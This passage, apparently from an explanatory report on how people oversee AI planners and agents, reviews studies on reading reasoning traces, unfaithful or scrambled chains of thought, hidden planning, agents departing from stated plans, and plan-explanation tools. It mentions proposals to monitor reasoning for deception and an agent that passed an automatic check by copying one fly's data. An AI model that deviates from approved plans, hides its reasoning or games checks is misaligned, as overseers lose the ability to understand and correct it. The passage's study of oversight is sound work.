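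The claim is right that reading is not enough, but it goes too far if it implies that people can govern only systems whose reasoning they can trace. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal compared the chatbot's answer with the airline's actual policy and held the airline responsible, without needing to find out why the chatbot had produced that answer. The head of IT can likewise forbid deletions, keep the old database running or cancel the migration without understanding the search.

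This kind of control has two drawbacks. Compensation can make up for a wrong answer about a fare, but it may not bring back deleted customer records. An overseer who doesn't understand a plan will also sometimes forbid a good one. If she understands the search, she can make finer distinctions, such as allowing batches for customers with their own accounts but not for those who share one.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

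The best evidence that people can learn from a search like this comes from Schut and colleagues, who tried to extract new ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to some of the world's strongest chess players. They began by comparing two lines of play from the same search, as in the explanation of the queen's retreat. For each position, they looked for a difference in the network's internal numbers between the line AlphaZero preferred and a worse one.

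The method represents a concept as a list of weights, one for each number in a layer. The sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its weight, measures how strongly the concept is present. This sum must be higher along the preferred line than along the worse one at every step, or lower at every step if the plan works by avoiding something. Among the lists that meet this condition, the method picks the one with the smallest weights overall, which tends to set most of them to zero.

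This produced far more concepts than anyone could study, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, and kept the concept if that version then did better on new examples. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because those concepts fit AlphaZero's games no better than they fit human games. Fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both stages, although many of the rejected ones may have been familiar ideas or have applied to only one position.

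Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved about four puzzles per concept unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried about four new puzzles per concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
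|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but their published counts give at least 0.3 if each concept is treated as one observation. With the larger error, the gain would probably still be more than chance, but the evidence is weaker than the reported error suggests.

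In one of the players' puzzles, most people would capture on the side of the board where Black's king is exposed and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues found it hard to name such ideas without oversimplifying them, and warn that their own descriptions may miss something. They avoided having to put the ideas into words by teaching with examples. The grandmasters also didn't have to read the whole search, since a few well-chosen lines from it were enough for them to make progress.

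It is less clear what the players learned. Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines. They acknowledge that the players may just have learned to look for strange moves, although players at this level do that anyway. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, which matters because each concept had only four at each stage. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

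The four world champions were also unusual learners. They had spent their lives on one game with fixed rules, and Schut and colleagues chose them because they expected that only experts at the limit of human knowledge could pick up these ideas. An operations manager who reviews migrations, hiring plans and delivery routes in the same week has no comparable expertise in any of them. Learning such ideas might still be worthwhile at a company that runs the same kind of migration every month, because a reviewer could use one recurring idea on many plans.

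A bigger limitation for oversight is that the study used AlphaZero's moves as the correct answers. That is reasonable because AlphaZero plays so much better than people, but it means the study measured how well the players learned to agree with the program, not whether they could tell when it was wrong. Even very strong programs have weaknesses. In 2023, the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by exploiting a weakness that another program had discovered. A student who had learned to choose that program's moves might have learned the same weakness. Similarly, if the migration evaluator overrates plans without a backup, teaching the head of IT to predict its choices would teach her to skip the backup.

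## What do people learn from reading an AI system's reasoning and its stated plan?

The head of IT can do little with the 16,384 numbers a chess program leaves behind for each position, but she can easily read a sentence from an agent built on a language model, such as "copying in batches keeps the shop open, so I'll start with last year's orders". If sentences like this showed how the agent arrived at its plan, reading them would bring her much closer to practical understanding. For that, she must draw the right conclusions from the text, and the agent's actions must match it.

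### The hope behind readable reasoning

By 2022, researchers had found that language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. Some people working on AI safety proposed using those steps for oversight, by making models reason in plain language and checking the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as an intention to deceive people or gain power. A developer could then block any answer that came from unacceptable reasoning, or train the model to reason differently.

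This works only if the written reasoning produces the answer. The proposal's supporters suggested testing that by corrupting part of the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed. They also considered building models with fewer layers, which can do less internal computation before each word and so depend more on what they have already written.

In 2023, a sceptic warned that words may not affect a model the way readers expect, even if the model isn't being deceptive. Researchers had already found odd strings of characters that made some GPT-3 models behave erratically for no apparent reason. An ordinary phrase in a reasoning trace might also affect a model in ways unrelated to the phrase's meaning. This was mostly speculation at the time. The sceptic spent a few hours looking for a harmless-looking phrase that would trigger bad behaviour in a simple agent, and didn't find one.

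Even completely honest reasoning will leave out a harmful side effect that the system never considered. If the migration agent schedules the copying jobs without thinking about invoices, its trace won't mention invoices, and the head of IT would have to work out the effect on them herself.

### Which sentence mattered?

To explain a decision from a reasoning trace, a reader has to work out which earlier sentences led to which later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how well people can do this. They had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve 15 school maths problems. They deleted one sentence from a model's reasoning and had the model generate a later sentence again from the remaining text before it. The models always chose the most probable next word, so any change came from the deletion. If the new sentence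 meant something different from the original, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. In each question, they saw a highlighted sentence from a reasoning trace and had to pick which one of four earlier sentences had influenced it. As a hint, they also saw how the highlighted sentence would have begun if the influential one had been missing. Participants averaged 29% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best reached 48%. People who had studied science or engineering, or who used AI often, did no better than the rest. Spending longer on a question didn't help either.

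Participants often agreed on a wrong answer. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was correct only 40% of the time.

One problem concerned a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. In its reasoning, the model wrote, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that led to this was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model would have started writing about what to find first. A reader might well guess that the source was a different sentence, which restated the problem, including the 60 metres.

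The example also shows why the 29% is easy to misread. Levy and colleagues measured influence on a later sentence, while an overseer usually wants to know what influenced the decision. Deleting "let me break this down" changed what the model wrote next, but the model might still have reached the same answer. Deleting the restatement probably made no difference because the model still had the original problem, which gave the same distance. A participant could be right about where that number came from and still be wrong about why the model mentioned it at that moment.

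The experiment shows that people can't tell, just by reading a model's reasoning, which sentences the model could have done without. This matters to an overseer who wants to know whether a reassuring sentence, such as "I should keep the old database as a fallback", had any effect on the plan. The experiment doesn't show that people misunderstand 71% of the reasoning.

Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek's traces but only 21% on Qwen's, which is below chance, so something in Qwen's text may have drawn them towards the wrong sentences. The researchers chose easy arithmetic so that the subject wouldn't confuse anyone. The reasoning behind a long migration plan might offer readers more clues about what depends on what, but it would also contain many more sentences, and readers would need to know something about databases.

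### Text that seems clear

Raw reasoning traces can be tiring to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 100 people each read five questions with their answers and one kind of reasoning, then rate the reasoning from 1 to 5. The questions were about facts that overlap in time, such as which job somebody held while living in a certain city. One group of 25 read raw traces from DeepSeek-R1. The others read summaries of those traces in under 100 words, explanations that another model wrote afterwards, or short traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts.

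| Kind of reasoning | "I could follow each step" | "No major gaps" | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 3.46 | 3.33 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.28 | 4.26 | 2.92 |
| Assembled by a program | 4.84 | 4.72 | 2.31 |

The raw traces were the hardest to follow, but when Bhambri and colleagues trained four small models on the different kinds of text, three of them became most accurate with the raw traces. A developer who wants both good performance and readable reasoning may therefore have to give people a text separate from the raw traces.

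Participants thought the summaries had fewer gaps than the raw traces, although a summary of fewer than 100 words has to leave out most of a long trace. Much of what it leaves out may be repetition, so the summaries weren't necessarily misleading. But participants were rating how complete the text seemed, and they had no way of knowing what was missing. The head of IT won't know either if the migration agent gives her a tidy summary.

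### Finding errors on purpose

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice errors in AI-written reasoning, which ratings can't show. Each of the 800 participants saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by an AI system's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step or added a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether they saw an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

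| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Missing steps were the hardest fault to find. When a step was missing, 39.4% of people reported an error, but probably fewer noticed the gap, since 15.5% reported an error even when the reasoning was sound. Removing a step raised the share of people who reported an error by only 24 percentage points, while adding a contradiction raised it by more than 50.

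A reader can notice a missing step only if she knows it belongs there, whereas a contradiction is visible on the page. Suppose the migration agent writes that it will back up the old database, copy the records and switch to the new one. The plan reads smoothly, and the head of IT may not notice that the agent never tests whether it can restore the backup. Park and colleagues also examined ordinary explanations from six AI models and found missing steps in roughly 56–68% of them. Some participants may have thought the missing steps were too obvious to state, in which case they overlooked less than the figures imply.

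Participants' trust in the system correlated strongly with their agreement with its verdict (0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Among people who read flawed reasoning, those who reported an error rated their trust at 1.99 on average, while those who missed the error rated theirs at 3.12, almost the same as people who read sound reasoning.

The study didn't vary agreement separately, so it doesn't establish that people stop checking once they like the answer. People may instead have disagreed because they had found an error. Each participant also answered all three questions about the same example, one after another, which may have made the answers more alike.

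The researchers varied the tone of the reasoning, using confident phrases such as "it is evident that" or cautious words such as "perhaps". When the wording was confident, 40.5% of people reported an error, compared with 50.4% when it was cautious. Their trust in the system hardly differed. Training an agent to sound confident could therefore make its mistakes harder to find without making people trust it more.

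Moral judgements about pictures are an especially hard test, because people can't look up the right answer. A reviewer of a migration plan can check the size of the database or the capacity of a server. But someone who has to approve 40 requests on a Saturday may read each one less carefully than a paid participant who sees only one.

In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 participants estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some participants saw how the model calculated a price from features such as floor area and the number of bathrooms, while others saw only the price. When the model used few features, people who saw the calculation were better at predicting its output. But they didn't follow its good estimates more closely, and they were worse at correcting it when it badly mispriced an unusual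 apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

This result is discouraging because the calculation was short and accurate, while a language model's reasoning trace may be neither. The participants became better at predicting the model but worse at spotting its faults, and practical understanding requires both abilities. An overseer who can predict that the agent will choose the batch plan may still not notice when that plan is bad.

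None of these experiments asked people to read an agent's long plan and decide whether to allow it. But together they show why a company shouldn't rely on reviewers saying that an agent's reasoning is clear. The company would learn more by planting known faults in some of the plans to see whether reviewers catch them.

### Right answers with invalid reasoning

A trace may also fail to support its own conclusion. This is hard to measure, because a program usually can't check reasoning in ordinary language. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using computer-generated maths problems with a known structure. A problem might ask how many organs there are in a salt marsh, given the number of manatees in it and the number of organs in each manatee. The structure determines which quantities every step should use, so a program can check a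 model's trace line by line.

The researchers trained a small language model, about the size of GPT-2 from 2019, only on valid solutions of up to 15 operations, then gave it longer problems.

| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

In one example, a model can get the right number from a wrong step. Each marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. To find the number of organs in a manatee, the model should start with the 21 glands. If it uses the 21 manatees instead, the total is the same but the reasoning is wrong. Among the 750 invalid traces that led to correct answers on the longest problems, about half had no faults in form or arithmetic. A reader could find the mistakes in those traces only by comparing each step with the problem.

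Lucky answers are more common in these problems than in ordinary arithmetic because numbers wrap around after 22, leaving only 23 possible answers. Always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time. The model was also tiny by current standards, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying their percentages to the most capable systems. They add that a model may have done useful reasoning internally even if its trace is invalid.

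The model's traces became less reliable on problems longer than those it had trained on, even though it had learned only from valid reasoning and nobody had given it a reason to hide anything. If the head of IT had checked the agent's reasoning on 20 small migrations and found it sound every time, she would have weaker evidence about a large migration than she might think.

### Work that a model never writes down

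The same experiments show that a model can do part of its work without writing it down. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model to give only answers. It solved 88% of problems within the training range, most of them short, but only 25% of those with 15 operations. The model that wrote out its steps solved 99% of the 15-operation problems. Longer problems therefore seem to require written steps, which is encouraging for oversight because an agent may need to write down at least some of its reasoning about a long and complicated plan.

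But the writing can help the model even when people can't read it. In another version, the researchers scrambled the first part of every training solution, leaving the right names and numbers in random order, and the model learned to write scrambled text too. With the first 10% of sentences scrambled, the model was as accurate as the one trained on clean solutions, though none of its traces passed the check. With 30% scrambled, it still solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model that wrote nothing.

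Another model, trained on solutions to entirely different problems, answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly, again mostly the short ones, while writing out steps that had nothing to do with the question. Nobody would deliberately build a product this way, but the result shows that a correct answer doesn't prove the text before it played a part.

Studying a model's internal activity provides more direct evidence of unwritten planning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model's internal activity represented "rabbit" before it had written any of the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The model had planned the end of the line in advance and written the earlier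 words to lead to it, but nothing in the text revealed this.

The rhyme example shows that full observability covers only the steps that somebody records. If a model considers and drops an option without writing it down, an overseer who reads every word won't learn that the option existed and can't include it when she calculates her coverage. The example doesn't show that agents conceal whole plans in their internal activity, because choosing a rhyme a few words ahead is much simpler than planning a migration.

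A reasoning trace without unnecessary steps isn't good evidence of planning either. Earlier researchers had credited models trained on these maths problems with planning ahead, partly because the models calculated only the quantities they needed. But every training problem asked about the last quantity in the chain. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about an earlier quantity, the model sometimes continued towards the last one anyway. On longer problems, this change raised the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps from 0.4% to 3.7%. That is still a small share, but nearly all the unnecessary steps led towards the last quantity, which suggests that some of the apparent planning came from the pattern in the training questions.

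### Do agents follow the plans they state?

A clear and sensible plan gives an overseer little assurance if the agent does not follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured plan adherence, the degree to which a system's actions follow its stated plan, for agents built on three language models. The agents did simulated household chores, completed tasks on websites and repaired real software.

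In the basic set-up, the agent first wrote a plan, then chose each action after seeing the result of the last. It could refer to its plan, but nothing forced it to follow the plan. A program then compared the plan with the record of the agent's actions. A run counted as following the plan only if the agent had carried out every step that the program could check, in the stated order. The agent could take extra actions between steps.

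| Tasks | Runs that followed the plan (range across three models) |
|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 22–27% |
| Websites (Mind2Web) | 28–45% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25% |
| Websites (WebArena) | 42–68% |

Oota and colleagues summarise the first three rows as about 22–45%, which leaves out the worst result, 12% for the model Gemma on software repairs.

Agents were less likely to follow longer plans. On household chores, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5–21% of those with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable because longer plans have more steps to miss. An agent with an 85% chance of following each step would follow a five-step plan 44% of the time and a seven-step plan 32% of the time. The actual decline was steeper, which suggests that agents would be even less likely to follow a plan for a ten-step migration.

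These percentages are rough because it is hard to tell whether an agent followed its plan. The researchers had two people judge 100 of the household runs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the program scored 0.31 with one person and 0.34 with the other, and the two people scored only 0.35 with each other. Two overseers who compare the same plan with the same record may therefore disagree about whether the agent followed it.

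Departing from the plan can also be the right thing to do. If the plan says to fetch a mug from the cupboard and the cupboard is empty, the agent should look elsewhere. An agent using DeepSeek-V4 completed 48% of the household chores but followed its plan in only 27% of runs, so it succeeded without following the plan in at least about a fifth of runs. But a successful departure can still be a problem for the person who approved the plan. If the migration agent skips the backup and nothing goes wrong, the company has still taken a risk that the head of IT never agreed to.

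Software can force an agent to keep to a plan's structure. Oota and colleagues built separate programs for different kinds of plan, one of which breaks the task into subtasks and hands them out in order. On household chores with DeepSeek-V4, the agent completed 84% of tasks with this approach, compared with 48% when it merely had a plan to refer to. On software repairs, the approach raised success from 36% to 44%. But on the household chores, the agent finished every part of only 37% of these plans within its allotted number of actions, so approving a plan still didn't guarantee that the agent would complete all of it.

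The best result on the household chores, 92%, came from search. The agent wrote several candidate plans and carried out each one separately, and an AI judge then picked the best outcome. Part of its advantage came from having more than one attempt. The agent produced only about three candidates per chore, which a person could easily read. But this method chooses between plans after carrying them all out, which is a problem for an overseer. It works in a simulated kitchen, but a company can't run three migrations on its only customer database. The company would have to test the plans on realistic copies, and would learn only about the effects that appear there.

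A plan's apparent quality was also a poor guide to whether it would work. Another AI judge scored the household plans from 0 to 3. With DeepSeek-V4, plans that the agent revised after each step scored 2.84 and led to success in 64% of tasks, while the search plans scored 2.53 and led to success in 91%. Within each kind of plan, the correlation between score and success was at most about 0.18.

People may still be able to learn something from reading a plan. Most of the scores were near the top of the scale, which left little variation to correlate with success, and a human expert might have noticed faults that the AI judge missed. But a reasonable plan can also fail because of something that happens while the agent is carrying it out, which reading the plan beforehand would not reveal.

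### When the output passes

An agent can have a sensible goal and reach an acceptable result through a faulty step, as happened with the agent that used one fruit fly to represent a whole group. Passi and Singh explain that it picked a fly with many labelled measurements and in effect copied its data to stand in for the others, and the agent's answer still passed the automatic check.

Like the model that used manatees instead of salivary glands, the agent got an acceptable number by a wrong method. This may not matter if nobody uses the method again. Suppose five flies move at 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16 millimetres per second, for an average of 10. An agent that uses only the third fly's speed gets the right answer. If the laboratory uses the same method on its next group and the agent picks the fastest fly, the answer could be 60% too high. Checking the first result more precisely wouldn't have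 revealed this risk.

Passi and Singh think that asking an agent to explain itself afterwards is a poor substitute for examining what it did, because the explanation may be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. But someone who didn't know the laboratory's proper method could have read the whole record and found nothing odd.

Experts don't always need to read much, however. In another task at the same laboratory, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher first checked a simple graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong before the agent began labelling. He could see this in seconds, without reading the agent's reasoning.

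Some mistakes wouldn't show up in the graph. The programming language Python starts counting at zero and MATLAB starts at one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code would still run, and both the graph and a plan to "label the frames in which the fly is walking" would look right. Only someone who knows about this kind of mistake is likely to check for it.

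For the migration, a similar quick check might be a chart of the number of orders per day in each database. If the agent had lost a whole batch, the two lines would separate, and the head of IT would see it immediately. If it had copied every order but assigned some to the wrong customers, the lines would still match, and the chart would not show the error.

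## What can grouping, comparing and mapping plans show a reviewer?

The chart of daily orders would help the head of IT check one migration. But a reviewer choosing among thousands of complete plans needs software to sort them, show which of her wishes conflict, and pick out a few to read. Much of this software comes from explainable planning, a field that tries to make automatic planners' choices understandable. These planners work from an exact list of possible actions and their effects, which is easier to write for delivery rounds than for a database migration.

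### Ten thousand plans in 32 groups

Suppose a company delivers medicines to a hospital and 30 pharmacies every morning. Its planner produces 10,000 complete plans, and a dispatcher has to approve one. A program checks every plan for five plan properties, which are features that a plan has or lacks: everything arrives by noon, two vans are enough, the hospital gets its delivery first, no route has a toll, and every driver gets a full break.

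Five yes-or-no properties allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so the plans fall into at most 32 groups. If 19 of those groups contain plans, the dispatcher could read one plan from each in about an hour and a half, at five minutes per plan. Reading all 10,000 would take more than 800 hours.

The reviewer can now answer questions that she couldn't have answered from a long list of plans, such as whether any plan finishes by noon with two vans, or which of the five properties the top-scoring plan lacks. The group sizes also show how varied the plans are. If 9,000 of the 10,000 plans are in one group, the planner has probably produced many variations on one idea, and being the best of 10,000 means less than it seems to.

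But the groups don't show how the plans differ on a sixth property. Suppose 100 of the plans leave insulin in an unrefrigerated van for hours. If such plans are equally common in every group, reading one plan from each of the 19 groups gives the dispatcher a 17% chance of seeing one, no better than reading 19 plans at random. In practice, the faulty plans would probably be in the groups she likes best, because skipping the stop at the cold store saves time, which makes these plans more likely to finish by noon and to get the highest score.

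Adding "insulin stays cold" to the list would solve this problem, but somebody would have to think of it. The list can't include every property that anyone might care about, because each new property doubles the number of possible groups. With 14 properties there are 16,384 possible groups, which is more than the number of plans.

### Asking for the plan one expected

Contrastive explanation answers questions of the form "why this plan and not that one?" *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites earlier findings that people who know a field well ask narrow questions like this more often than general "how" or "what" questions.

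*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) proposes adding the method as a wrapper around whatever planner a company already has. The wrapper takes the planning problem, the current plan and the user's question, and turns the question into a slightly different planning problem. The same planner then solves this new problem, producing a second plan to compare with the first.

Suppose the chosen plan sends van 2 to the hospital and finishes at 11:40. The dispatcher asks why van 1 doesn't go there, since its driver knows the loading bay. The wrapper adds a requirement that van 1 deliver to the hospital, and the planner's new plan finishes at 12:10. She now knows that her change would delay the finish by 30 minutes and can decide whether using van 1 is worth the delay.

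If a reviewer asks why no van stops at the cold store, a planner required to include that stop could add one at which the driver does nothing. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a safeguard against this, which accepts a new plan only if the suggested action helps to achieve one of the goals, directly or through later actions.

The comparison is also unfair if the planner's second plan is poor, because the dispatcher's idea will then look worse than it is. The method in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* changes the problem and replans repeatedly to find an alternative that is competitive with the original on measures such as duration and number of steps.

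If a reviewer suggests several actions at once, there may be no plan that contains them all. *RADAR-X* (2020) describes a planning interface that looks for parts of the suggestion that fit into a workable plan, leaving out as little as possible, and lets the user choose between them. Ten suggested actions have 1,024 subsets to consider, and 20 have more than a million.

Contrastive explanation covers only the alternatives the dispatcher thinks of, and every alternative relies on the same model of the world as the original plan. If that model doesn't include temperature, a plan that keeps the insulin cold will simply look slower.

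### Which wishes exclude each other?

*A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler et al., 2020) presents a method that covers all possible plans, including those the planner never generated. The user gives a program the planning problem, including any budget and compulsory goals, and a list of plan properties. The program looks for every minimal conflict, which is a set of properties that no plan can have together, but if any one property is dropped, some plan can have all the rest. The software uses the resulting list of conflicts to answer the user's questions.

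Suppose the program finds two minimal conflicts among the dispatcher's five properties. No plan can combine a noon finish with a two-van limit and full breaks for every driver, or combine a noon finish with visiting the hospital first and avoiding tolls. If the current plan finishes by noon with two vans and she asks why the drivers don't get full breaks, the answer is that full breaks would require giving up either the noon finish or the two-van limit.

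Seven of the 32 groups combine all the properties of at least one conflict, so they will stay empty however long the planner searches. None of the 10,000 plans fell into six other groups. Those combinations may be impossible for some other reason, or the planner may have missed them. The dispatcher couldn't have learned which empty groups were impossible by sorting the plans she had.

The conflicts also show what she could give up. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that any plan must drop at least one property from every conflict. She could drop the noon finish and keep everything else. If she insists on noon, she has to give up either the two-van limit or the breaks, and also either the hospital's priority or the avoidance of tolls. That makes five ways to resolve the conflicts, and in each case no plan could keep all the remaining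 properties and also restore a dropped one.

*A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) argues that a planner should return a plan for every such combination when it doesn't know which one the user prefers. The dispatcher would then have five plans to read. But this shortlist assumes that only the listed properties matter. Suppose a plan keeps the insulin cold, visits the hospital first, avoids tolls and allows full breaks, but needs three vans and finishes after noon. If keeping the insulin cold isn't a listed property, an otherwise identical plan that needs only two vans but leaves the insulin warm would replace it on the list, because the program would count one more property in its favour.

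The number of minimal conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of properties. With 14 properties there could be as many as 3,432, although real problems usually have far fewer. In tests on adapted benchmark problems, Eifler et al. found that computing all the conflicts was reasonably feasible, and that answering a question about a single property was much more efficient. A later paper by Eifler et al., *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, introduced much faster algorithms and allowed properties about the order of events, such as "the van visits the cold store before the hospital". To keep answers manageable, *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) suggests focusing on the latest changes that made the user's wishes impossible to satisfy together.

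In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022) tested whether these explanations help people. They used three planning tasks, each with 50 people who could ask questions about conflicts and 50 who couldn't. Participants chose some properties, received a plan with those properties, and then tried to improve on it for up to 30 minutes. Each property was worth a fixed number of points, and participants earned a bonus for a high total.

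| Task | Properties | Minimal conflicts | Effect of explanations on points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family errands | 13 | 25 | Significantly higher throughout |
| Parcel transport | 15 | 37 | Significantly higher from 15 minutes on |
| Mars rover | 14 | 102 | No significant difference |

Participants rated the helpfulness of the explanations at about 6 out of 7 on average in all three tasks, including the rover task, where the explanations made no significant difference. Anyone relying on these ratings would have thought the explanations worked equally well in every task. People who had used the tool before did better on the rover task, so practice may matter more when there are many conflicts.

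The researchers excluded people who could ask questions but never did, and about a quarter of first-time users dropped out. They could not exclude similar people from the group without explanations, so those who remained in the group with explanations may have been more diligent, which could account for some of their advantage. The study also measured how well people traded off the listed properties, not whether they noticed that an important one was missing.

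In a pilot study by Fouilhé and colleagues, people without planning expertise often struggled to form questions and asked only a narrow range of them. The researchers therefore used language models to suggest questions and to translate ordinary sentences into a form the planner can use, while conventional algorithms compute the answers. Users can also add new goals in their own words. If the dispatcher typed "never leave insulin in a warm van" and the planner's model didn't include temperature, the translator should return nothing, so she would at least learn that the planner can't take her concern into account.

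### A short list of different plans

A dispatcher who doesn't know what to ask might prefer to compare a few good plans. Top-k planning continues searching after it finds the cheapest plan and returns the k cheapest plans. These can be nearly identical. If a van can visit four neighbouring pharmacies in any order at almost the same cost, those 24 orders could fill a list of the 20 cheapest plans.

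Diverse planning also needs a measure of how different two plans are. A simple one is the share of all their actions that appear in only one of the two plans. Two plans of ten actions each that share eight have 12 distinct actions between them, of which four appear in only one plan, so their distance is 4/12, or 0.33. If they shared only two actions, the distance would be 16/18, or 0.89. A diverse planner outputs a set of acceptable plans that are far apart by this measure.

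Finding the most varied five plans out of 10,000 is impractical because there are about 830 quadrillion possible sets. A program can instead start with the cheapest plan and repeatedly add the plan farthest from those already on the list. This takes about 40,000 comparisons and usually gives a reasonably varied list, though not necessarily the most varied one.

The size of a difference in actions may not match its importance. If a safe plan adds only a stop at the cold store to the cheapest plan's 20 actions, the distance between them is 1/21, or about 0.05, and the program will almost certainly leave the safe plan off the list. Measuring distance by plan properties would help only if one of those properties concerned temperature.

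An experiment in *RADAR* (Grover, Sengupta and colleagues, 2020) suggests why people may want more than one option. The RADAR software helps a fire chief plan the response to a fire. Fire chiefs were hard to recruit, so the researchers tested similar software on 56 students, who planned the courses and other steps needed for a degree. Students who could ask for a suggested plan did so about four times each, but then deleted and added many items. The researchers concluded that the planner had missed preferences the students hadn't stated. A varied list might have included something closer to what they wanted, but RADAR offered only one optimal plan at a time, and the researchers left diverse and top-k planning for later work.

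### When the reviewer and the planner assume different things

A plan can also look wrong because the reviewer and the planner have different information. In model reconciliation, a program takes the plan, the planner's model and an estimate of what the reviewer believes. It then searches for corrections to the reviewer's beliefs that would make the plan seem sensible to her, and lists them.

Suppose the plan sends van 1 on a long detour, and the dispatcher thinks this is a mistake. The planner's model includes a bridge weight limit that she isn't taking into account, so the explanation is that van 1 is too heavy for the bridge. If she knows that the city lifted the limit last month, she can reject the explanation and have the planner try again without the limit. RADAR gives a fire chief this choice for each part of an explanation. Model reconciliation can therefore expose a mistaken assumption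 that affects all 10,000 plans.

Grover and colleagues describe four kinds of explanation, which differ in length and in how hard they are to compute.

| Explanation | What the reviewer sees | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Model patch | Every difference between the two models | Long and partly irrelevant |
| Plan patch | Differences that concern actions in the plan | Quick to compute but often wordy |
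| Minimally complete | The smallest set of differences that explains the plan | Slow to compute, and may seem incomplete once she learns of other differences |
| Minimally monotonic | The smallest set that remains enough whatever she learns later | May be longer than the minimally complete set |

If the models differ in 12 places, there are 4,096 sets of differences that might explain the plan, and testing each set can require solving a planning problem. The students' software had to respond quickly, so it used plan patches.

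Students who had both suggestions and a function that identified specific mistakes finished significantly faster than students who had neither. Neither function alone made a significant difference. The experiment shows almost nothing about the value of the explanations, because students rarely opened them. Students opened explanations 0.14 times on average if they could only request suggestions, and 0.91 times if they could also check for mistakes. Many said they preferred the checking function, which showed them what was wrong when they were stuck.

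People may be more interested in a planner's assumptions when they have a particular doubt. In the experiment by Eifler and colleagues, participants who received no explanations could suggest ones they would have liked. About 14% of their suggestions were about what the planner's model allowed, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to pick up.

A company would also need a good estimate of what its reviewers believe. The students' software avoided this problem by assuming that they knew none of the rules. But a dispatcher knows a lot that nobody has written down. If the model of her beliefs omits that insulin spoils in the heat, the program won't find that difference.

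### Maps of a reasoning trace

An agent built on a language model usually has no exact model of the world for these methods to work on, but it does leave a reasoning trace. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes software in which a second language model sorts a long trace into up to four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking and revising it, and giving the final answer. The second model also labels and summarises the steps in each phase. The reader sees the phases as nested boxes or a timeline, and can click through to the original text.

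Eighteen people each reviewed three traces, one as plain text and one in each display. The traces came from a reading exercise, a school maths problem and a logic puzzle.

| Result | Plain text | Nested boxes | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participants' summary of the model's strategy (median, 0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Found the point where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
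| Judged correctly whether the answer was right | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Ease of the task (median, 1–7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
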